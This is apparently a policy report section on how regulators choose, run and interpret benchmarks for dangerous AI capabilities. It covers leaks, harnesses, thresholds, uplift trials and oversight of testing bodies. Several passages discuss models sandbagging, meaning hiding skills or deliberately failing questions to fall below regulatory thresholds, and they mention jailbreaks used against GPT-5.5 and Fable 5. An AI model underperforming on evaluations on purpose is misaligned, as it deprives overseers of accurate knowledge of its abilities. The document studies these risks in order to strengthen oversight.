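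When a model scores low, the transcript can show that it refused, gave up early or wrote that a high score would be unwelcome. But a model could also hide its ability without leaving any of these signs.

### Removing safeguards

To measure what a model can do, testers need a version that doesn't refuse their requests. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

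A developer that has "removed" a model's safeguards may have switched off only the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, so the model still refuses because of its training. For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI switched off these filters on the American models but left every model's trained refusals in place. The scores could therefore still understate what the models can do.

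How much refusals affect a model's score depends on the test. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of 10 ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working exploits without stating a criminal purpose. Refusals therefore probably lowered its ExploitBench score very little, though a different model might refuse both kinds of request.

Testing an unfiltered model also can't show whether the safeguards work in the version customers get. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards, in six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration. A regulator should test an unfiltered version for dangerous capabilities and the release version for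 safeguards, and confirm that both use the same underlying model.

### Stronger elicitation

CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Z.ai wanted high scores, so it had good reason to share an effective prompt. If a developer wants a low score on a cyber test, testers may have to find the best prompts and tools themselves.

Testers can at least check whether a model matches the scores its developer published. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on two public tests to rule out mistakes in its own setup. The same check could reveal that a developer had supplied a weaker model, but not if the model was weaker only at hacking.

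*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss dangerous capabilities, and distinguishes three levels of access. With "black-box" access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. "Grey-box" access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to words. "White-box" access lets them examine the whole model and train it further.

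Further training may be the best defence against sandbagging. If a model can already exploit a flaw but hides this in testing, a little training on correct solutions should reveal the skill, whereas a model that lacks the skill would probably need much more. The Administrator would need practice tasks that don't appear in the final test, and would have to avoid training the model so heavily that it learned the dangerous skill being tested for.

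All this takes time, and evaluators get different amounts of it. Charnock and colleagues report that the British institute and the testing organisation Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while some evaluators get more than 20 working days. However long testers spend, a low score shows only that they failed to find the ability. Better elicitation makes a low score stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, but can't prove it.

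### Testing without revealing the tasks

Test tasks are hard to keep secret if a model runs on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send the tasks there and the developer can record them. The tester can withhold the answers and the scoring software, but a company with hundreds of engineers can solve the tasks itself. This can't help the model being tested, because its training is over, but it could help the next one. The developer might also recognise the tester's account and connect it to a weaker model.

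CAISI used cloud services to query the OpenAI and Anthropic models in its GLM-5.2 report, so some of PortBench has passed through computers that CAISI doesn't control, though that isn't evidence that anyone kept a copy. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so their developers never saw the tasks. PortBench is therefore better protected from the Chinese developers than from the American ones that cooperate with CAISI.

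The simplest solution is a contract that forbids the developer to keep the test data. It's cheap, but hard to verify.

Giving the regulator a copy of the weights is a stronger arrangement, but the regulator then needs expensive chips, engineers who can run a frontier model properly, and very good security, because the weights may be the developer's most valuable possession. The centre's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, according to Edwards, although NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre as leading unclassified evaluations. A classified facility solves the problem only if the model runs inside it, because the developer's staff may see any prompts sent to the company's servers.

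A secure enclave would let the tester run a benchmark without seeing the model's weights or revealing the tasks to the developer. The enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware that even the computer's owner can't read. The tester and the developer first agree on a program to run the test. The hardware then issues a signed statement that it is running only this program. Once both sides have checked the statement, the developer sends the weights and the tester sends the tasks, both encrypted. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the agreed results.

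Using an enclave requires both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer and to inspect the program carefully, since a badly written one could leak the tasks in an error message. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to be easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before evaluators can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also require everyone to be online at the same time, and they could hinder elicitation because the developer might have to approve every change to the harness.

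CAISI is studying this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with data that its owners can't share. NIST's *Announcement* of their agreement (March 2026) describes research into evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. They plan to use OpenMined's PySyft, among other tools. According to Executive Gov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*, PySyft lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it or getting a copy.

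The announcement is a research plan and reports no results. Its examples are measurements of effects on work and productivity, which are easier to start with than weapons tests. An Administrator shouldn't assume that a secure system for testing frontier models will be ready when a law takes effect.

### Sworn statements and penalties

The Administrator could also require a senior executive to swear that the developer supplied the same model it will sell, apart from listed safeguards, and that nobody trained it to do badly on dangerous tasks. Most usefully, the executive could also swear that the company has disclosed its own best results on similar tests. A company that knows its model scored 75% internally would then have to explain a 50% score on the official test or lie about the internal result, and there would probably be evidence of the lie in emails and test records.

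Some rules of this kind already exist for ordinary benchmarks. In its separate GenAI programme, NIST forbids participants from training on the public data it releases or sharing its test materials with anyone else. These rules make the limits clear to honest participants, but NIST can enforce them only if it learns of a violation.

Fines may not deter false statements if the chance of being caught is low. Suppose a false statement lets a company release a model a month early, which is worth $50 million, and has a 10% chance of being caught. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53, would cost the company $100,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to outweigh the gain. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would reach that for a company with turnover of about $17 billion.

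Prison sentences might deter individual executives more effectively, and protecting whistleblowers would make discovery more likely. But the Center for AI Policy's draft covers only intentional sabotage. Sworn statements are also limited to what the signer knows, so everyone involved could sign truthfully if a model sandbagged without its developer's knowledge.

### Protections for each kind of error

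| Protection | Scores that are too high | Scores that are too low |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out or fresh tasks, including AITE's | Strong while the tasks stay secret | Stops training to fail particular tasks |
| Public against held-out comparison | Can detect large leaks | Can detect deliberate failure on public tasks |
| Marker strings | Catch some accidental leaks | No help |
| Committing to a suite | Stops the tester from picking flattering results | Stops the tester from picking damning results |
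| Transcript review | Good against cheating during the test | Finds refusals and careless sandbagging |
| Removing safeguards | No help | Good against refusals and filters |
| Stronger elicitation | No help, and can inflate scores if testers tune on the real tasks | The best available protection |
| Secure testing | Keeps the tasks secret for later models | Makes it harder to swap in a weaker model |
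| Sworn statements and penalties | Some deterrence | Some deterrence, but not against the model's own sandbagging |

Secrecy can interfere with elicitation. Developers often know how to get the best results from their models, but a tester can't ask them for detailed advice on a secret task without revealing it. An Administrator can partly solve this by giving developers separate practice tasks and asking them to tune the prompts and tools on those. For models that might be dangerous, it should spend more on elicitation than on making the questions even more secret, because a low score is easiest to fake when nobody has seriously challenged it.

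## How does the choice of benchmarks affect the regulator's decision?

In April 2026 CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it less capable than its developer had, mainly because CAISI and DeepSeek had chosen different tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On the nine benchmarks that CAISI reported on 1 May, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Neither side's scores seem to be wrong, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on the science test GPQA-diamond to check its own setup.

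### Two months behind or eight?

These are CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 and two American models:

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (held-out) | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
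| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

On the bottom six benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%, so an official who picked only those six would have called the models equal. On the top three, DeepSeek V4 averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%.

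DeepSeek V4 may have seen some of the public tasks in training, which would explain why it did worse on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but it also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public. Saturation probably matters too, since all three models score at least 90% on GPQA-diamond and the mathematics tests, which leaves little room for their scores to differ.

CAISI combines the scores into one number per model, using the item response model described in the previous section. It sets the ability scale so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model solves a task half the time, with odds of 1 to 1, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91% of the time. On a task that the weaker model already solves 90% of the time, the same 400 points raise the chance only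 to about 99%.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, the scale predicts that Opus 4.6 will solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The scale lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, but it assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything. Opus 4.6 rates higher than DeepSeek V4 on the scale, yet DeepSeek V4 is ahead on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. The ratings also depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI counts its five subjects equally, but cyber and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each in the table. If that rule were applied to these nine benchmarks alone, the three with the most weight would account for half the total.

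Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, their newsletter on openly available models, criticised all three benchmarks that produce the gap. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of the hacking puzzles and estimated the rest of the score statistically. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't examine it. And CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Brand and Lambert also objected to the simple harness, which gives a model a command line and a fixed budget of text, whereas developers train their models to work in much richer coding tools. They pointed out that PortBench-style results make translating a program into another programming language look very hard, even though somebody had just translated Bun, a large software project, with changes to a million lines.

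CAISI doesn't seem to have replied to them. It did disclose the estimated score and the different scoring method in its report, and its commitment to the suite in advance partly answers any charge of cherry-picking. But an agency can commit in advance to a harness that understates a model's ability. The objection applies to the American models too, so it's unclear whether better harnesses would narrow the gap or widen it. Brand thinks the Chinese and other open models are closer to the leaders than Lambert does.

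Other estimates of the lag vary just as much. Brand and Lambert report that Epoch AI's index, which also combines many benchmarks, gives a lag of three to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that on private benchmarks the best open models matched the best closed ones from 8–10 months earlier. On public benchmarks, the gap looked almost half as large. The private-benchmark result supports CAISI's figure, though several of those benchmarks weren't fully private and some of the older scores came from developers.

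### Choosing between two cyber tests

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, gives two different lags. The model, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but in cyber it was similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. So it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in the subject that American officials worry about most. Its developer, Z.ai, had published no cyber scores, so a regulator relying on developers' reports would have had no cyber results to judge it by.

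Even within cyber, the ranking depends on the test:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |

A law regulating every model that scores at least 50% on ExploitBench would cover only Mythos Preview. The same threshold on the hacking puzzles would also cover GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 would be so close to 50% that chance might decide whether it was covered. An Administrator who defines the harm first has a good reason to prefer one test. For the gang that wants to shut down a hospital, ExploitBench measures a necessary step, turning a known flaw into a working attack. The puzzles cover a wider range of skills, many of which the gang may not need.

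Officials also choose which models to compare against. Later in July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench on a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models, which the two governments' testers didn't name, averaged 76.2%. A model looks much further behind when it is compared with its best few rivals than with a typical one, and readers can't judge the choice of rivals without knowing their names.

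These lags contribute to a debate in Washington about whether American companies have enough of a lead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people there how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian argues that fear of losing a race matters more than the numbers. A lag in months is also a relative measure, so it is as poor a guide to dangerous capabilities as a relative threshold.

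### One model, two harnesses

The harness can change a score even more than the choice of benchmark. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of simple games whose rules a model must work out by playing, without instructions. Its score depends partly on how few moves it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports results for the same model under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

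| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

GPT-6 Astra would score far below an 80% threshold with the Standard harness and far above it with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort, because the model didn't have to work out the same game repeatedly.

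OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester got 48%. It argues that testers should use the settings its customers get. ARC Prize replies, in effect, that a shared harness allows fair comparisons between companies, and it now publishes both results.

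Even journalists covering the subject have mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize's shared harness makes sense for ranking companies' models. OpenAI's argument is stronger for testing dangerous capabilities, where tuned prompts are also better than standard ones. But OpenAI, like Z.ai with its mathematics prompt, volunteered its settings because it wanted a higher score, and an Administrator can't count on companies to volunteer theirs.

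The Administrator also has to set the threshold for a particular harness. Suppose it chose 60% because models that scored that high in a bare harness gave red-teamers real help. If it later adopts a richer harness, weaker models may also reach 60%, so it would have to adjust the threshold as it would for a new test.

### Close to the threshold

Even with the right test and a good harness, luck affects the result. The invented cyber test has 500 questions and a 60% threshold. A model's true ability is the share it would solve of all the questions of that kind that anyone might write. A model with a true ability of 63% would get 315 right on average, but it may do better or worse on these particular 500.

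The standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true ability and n the number of questions. For this model it is √(0.63 × 0.37/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The model will therefore score below the 60% threshold about 8% of the time. With only 50 questions, the standard error is 6.8 points and the model will score below the threshold about 28% of the time.

A model that belongs below the threshold can also reach it by chance. A model with a true ability of 57% scores at least 60% about 10% of the time on 500 questions and 39% of the time on 50. The Administrator would need about 1,400 questions to reduce the risk of missing the 63% model from 8% to 1%.

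This assumes that the questions are independent. If the 500 consist of 100 groups of five nearly identical programs, and a model that solves one program always solves the rest of its group, the test is only as precise as one with 100 independent questions. The 63% model would then escape about 23% of the time. Counting similar questions separately can therefore make a benchmark look more precise than it is.

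Leaks and sandbagging cause a different sort of error. Suppose 20% of the 500 questions have leaked and a model has memorised the answers. If its true ability is 50%, it gets all 100 leaked questions right and about 200 of the other 400. Its total of 300 is exactly on the threshold, when it should be well below. Now suppose a model with a true ability of 63% deliberately fails 5% of the questions it could solve. It loses about 16 correct answers, and its expected score drops to 59.85%, just below the threshold.

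The table gives the chance of a wrong decision in each case, for three lengths of test.

| Model | Right decision | 50 questions | 500 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ability 63% | Regulate | 28% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| True ability 57% | Don't regulate | 39% | 10% | Almost 0% |
| True ability 50%, a fifth of the questions leaked | Don't regulate | 56% | 52% | 51% |
| True ability 63%, fails 5% of what it could solve | Regulate | 45% | 51% | 58% |

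More questions get rid of bad luck but do nothing about leaks or sandbagging. For the sandbagging model, a longer test even makes the wrong answer more likely, because it measures the false score more precisely. Esposito and Zhang express the same distinction in their formula for a score:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic error, ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. Increasing B reduces the noise but never removes the systematic error. When officials publish a score with a margin of error, that margin usually covers only the noise.

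A real test has similar margins of error. On DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that FedScoop described, a score of 67% on 600 questions has a 95% margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. A threshold anywhere between 63% and 71% would leave real doubt about which side of it the model falls on, even if the model did not deliberately underperform.

### Does a high score mean danger?

This arithmetic assumes that true ability on the test is what the Administrator cares about. A human uplift trial is needed to find out whether a high score means that a model can help someone do harm.

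The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study run in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet without AI (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, without instructions from staff, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a standard carrier that laboratories use to deliver genes.

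The AI group could use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began. It was the share of people who completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus).

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

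The same generation of models had done much better on benchmarks. Hong and colleagues report that leading models beat experts on questions about biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% in the spring of 2025, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. A regulator that set its threshold at the experts' level would have regulated o3, yet novices who used it in the trial did no better on the main measure than those who didn't.

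Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and can tell when an answer is wrong, but a novice often can't. When participants had to choose pieces of DNA, for example, the models often gave them wrong sequences, and the AI group asked for the right materials no more often than the other group. Participants may also have used the models badly, since they had only four hours of training and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment.

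The trial doesn't prove that the models were harmless, because so few people finished that it had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The margin of error on the main result runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. When the researchers pooled all five tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

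Unlike real attackers, the trial's participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their task easier. But they couldn't study outside the sessions, and a group with some trained members might get much more out of the same models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. The analysis was registered in advance and the judges didn't know which group each participant was in, which should have limited any influence on the result. The bigger problem for a regulator in late 2026 is that the trial tested models from the summer of 2025.

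Good answers to biology questions were probably not enough to make those models very useful to novices in a laboratory. Cyberattacks may be different, because a model can do much of the work itself. A model that writes a working exploit during a test has already produced something an attacker needs. An Administrator should therefore be more willing to act on a high cyber score than on a high biology score.

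### False alarms and misses

Since an official can never be certain, the best threshold depends on which mistake costs more. A false alarm regulates a harmless model, and a miss lets a dangerous one through. Suppose officials estimate that there is a probability p that a model is dangerous. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, they should regulate when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F/(F + M).

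Suppose a false alarm delays a product and costs $20 million, while a miss leads on average to $980 million of damage that regulation would have prevented. Officials should then regulate any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. If a false alarm instead forces a company to stop training and costs it $500 million, the threshold rises to about 34%. For the same model and test, the right threshold is much lower when the consequences for the developer are mild.

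The American order asks a developer for up to 30 days of early access, so a low threshold would do little harm. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would stop training, so an Administrator would be making a serious mistake by using the same low threshold there.

The companies seem to have reasoned similarly. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. Given the laboratory trial, some of those decisions may have been false alarms, but they still look sensible because extra filters are a small burden compared with an epidemic. False alarms also have drawbacks that are harder to see. A filter that blocks poisoners also blocks some honest chemists, and holding back a good hacking model delays the people who would use it to repair hospital software.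 Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can also entrench measures that don't work.

Misses are worse when they can't be undone. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can restrict the model after someone discovers a problem. Once people have downloaded a model such as GLM-5.2, nobody can take it back, and CAISI notes that users who run it themselves can get around its safeguards. Under the formula, the threshold should therefore be lower for downloadable models. By contrast, the White House plan would reportedly exempt cheaper downloadable models. That may be justified if they are far too weak to be dangerous, but their low price doesn't show that they are.

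### Benchmarks as a first screen

An Administrator could also use benchmark scores only to choose which models get a deeper evaluation, such as red-teaming by experts, and then base the determination on everything the evaluators find.

Suppose officials assess 40 models a year with the 500-question test. Four are dangerous and have a true ability of 63%, ten are harmless and have 55%, and the other 26 have 40%. If officials classify a model as dangerous only when it scores at least 60%, there is about a 27% chance that at least one of the four dangerous models will score below that by chance. If they instead give a deeper evaluation to every model that scores at least 50%, the chance of missing a dangerous one at this stage is practically zero. But nearly all of the ten harmless models would also need the deeper evaluation, so evaluators would have to examine about 14 models instead of the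 roughly four that would score at least 60%.

At a guessed $500,000 each, 14 evaluations would cost $7 million. That is a small sum for the industry but not for CAISSI, its American tester. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The proposal needs either more public money or a fee from developers.

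A low screening threshold also makes small-scale cheating useless. If the 63% model deliberately failed 5% of the questions it could solve, it would still score about 60% and go on to the evaluators. Even if it failed 10%, it would almost always score above 50%. If it failed 30%, its expected score would drop to 44% and it would almost certainly avoid further evaluation. Cheating on that scale should leave more traces, but officials don't normally look hard at models that have scored below the threshold.

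Poor elicitation is probably a bigger danger, because testers are most tempted to save money on a first screen. Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort in the Standard harness, so a 50% threshold would have screened it out, even though it could score 98% in a better harness. The screen needs a low threshold and a strong harness, and the Administrator should also send a few randomly chosen low-scoring models for the full evaluation. If one of them turned out to be dangerous, officials would know the screen was failing.

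Screening also works better in some subjects than in others. ExecutiveGov, summarising the draft guidance that NIST released for comment in January, reports that automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with verifiable answers. They are less effective when a human is part of what the evaluator wants to study. Benchmarks are therefore better suited to testing whether a model can find software flaws than whether it can teach a novice to work in a laboratory. In biology, a very low score is still useful, since a model that knows little about viruses can't teach anyone to make one, but a high score should lead only to further questions.

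The deeper evaluation also has limits. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, and two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out before it finished. The results appeared six months after the last session. No developer would wait that long for a determination, and the early access under the American order lasts at most 30 days. For an individual model, officials will have to rely on quicker methods, such as red-teaming and giving the model extra training to expose hidden skills. They could run a trial with novices every year or two, on models with a range of benchmark scores, to help decide where to set the screening threshold. That would probably be a better use of a slow and expensive method than applying it to each release.

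Developers would find their duties somewhat harder to predict under this system than under a fixed threshold, because a panel of evaluators would have to weigh a red team's findings against a mediocre score, and two panels might disagree. But a fixed threshold doesn't give much certainty to a company whose model scores 59% or 61%, because another set of questions could reverse the result. The Administrator could make the outcome more predictable by publishing in advance which findings would put a model in the regulated group, such as a red team breaking into a replica of a hospital network with the model's help.

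## Who checks the body that chooses?

The officials who choose and apply a test can make mistakes, give in to political pressure or have interests of their own. Most of the American evidence on these risks concerns CAISI, which has worked more openly than the NSA. The risks are mostly unconfirmed for the NSA's classified benchmarking, because outsiders can't see whether anything has gone wrong.

### Mistakes, politics and conflicts of interest

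Even good testers make mistakes. CAISI left an answer in a configuration file, AISI ran an unsolvable task, and Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of its mathematics problems. The public knows about these faults because the testers disclosed them. Nobody has reported a fault in the NSA's test, but no outsider has been able to check it.

Political pressure is better documented. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign only days after he began leading CAISI. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times carried. The White House also told the centre to take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The next director resigned after a few months, and AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the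 head of NIST was filling in. Politicians have therefore influenced who runs the centre and what it tells the public, but there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, objected to the halt in the centre's reports. In a letter to the White House, he asked it to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

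The government also depends on the companies it tests. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said the agency was negotiating for "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). He didn't say whether any company had let the NSA see an unreleased one. The NSA wants to use these models as well as test them. Defense One (2026) reported that the agency was already trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An agency that needs a company's product might go easy on it, or might threaten a slow review to get better terms, though both are only worries so far.

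Contractors can have conflicts too. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which built DualChem with CAISSI. Meta therefore part-owns the company that wrote a government test its own models might have to take. Nothing suggests that Scale has shared questions with Meta or favoured its models. But a government contract could require test builders to disclose their owners and customers, and to keep the people who write secret questions away from those who sell training data. Having another organisation write some of the questions would also help. If Meta's models did unusually well or badly on Scale's questions, officials would know to investigate.

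### The Fable 5 restriction

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows what can happen when officials restrict a model without a published test. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic received a letter requiring government permission before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. This included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

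The government said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, a CNN story (Gold, 2026), identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The law firm Steptoe describes a method that got Fable 5 to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how one could be exploited.

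The department doesn't seem to have published a benchmark score, a threshold or a comparison with other models. The comparison would have been especially useful, because switching off Fable 5 did little to protect a hospital if competitors' models gave the same help. The government had a much stronger case if only Fable 5 gave it. Testers could have tried the same method on several models within days, but outsiders don't know whether they did.

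The legal basis was also unclear. Just Security explains that export law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, as it has often done for computer chips going to China. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted people from every foreign country. The letter also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

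In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked the department for its legal authority and evaluation method (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). One department had therefore decided that the model was dangerous and restricted it, without the consultation that Executive Order 14409 requires for setting a threshold.

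The restriction ended through negotiation. On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that Mythos 5 was still available only to selected American organisations.

Anthropic had to make some promises. The Commerce Secretary wrote that it had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). According to Steptoe, it also agreed to look for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. Anthropic also trained a new safety filter, which the Commerce Department's AI lab tested. The filter blocks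 the jailbreak but also rejects more programming requests that are harmless.

No one can tell from the public evidence whether the restriction was justified. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that even if it was, the government had to improvise with powers not designed for AI models, and gave the company no due process. That criticism seems right. If the government had published its method and threshold, Anthropic could have started on the repair on the first day, or shown that same day that the officials were wrong.

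### Separating the standard-setter from the assessor

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects to a similar concentration of power in the classified benchmarking. The Federation reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, though the order is unclear on the second point. It argues that combining these jobs leaves nobody with the expertise to catch errors.

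This overstates the problem slightly, since the Treasury and CISA help build the process and could spot some mistakes. But they aren't outside reviewers, because they share responsibility for the process.

The Federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors, with federal agencies making the final decision. These centres are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. The Federation suggests four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access.

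These centres are more independent of the companies than of the government. All four work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre might hesitate to criticise its main customer's test.

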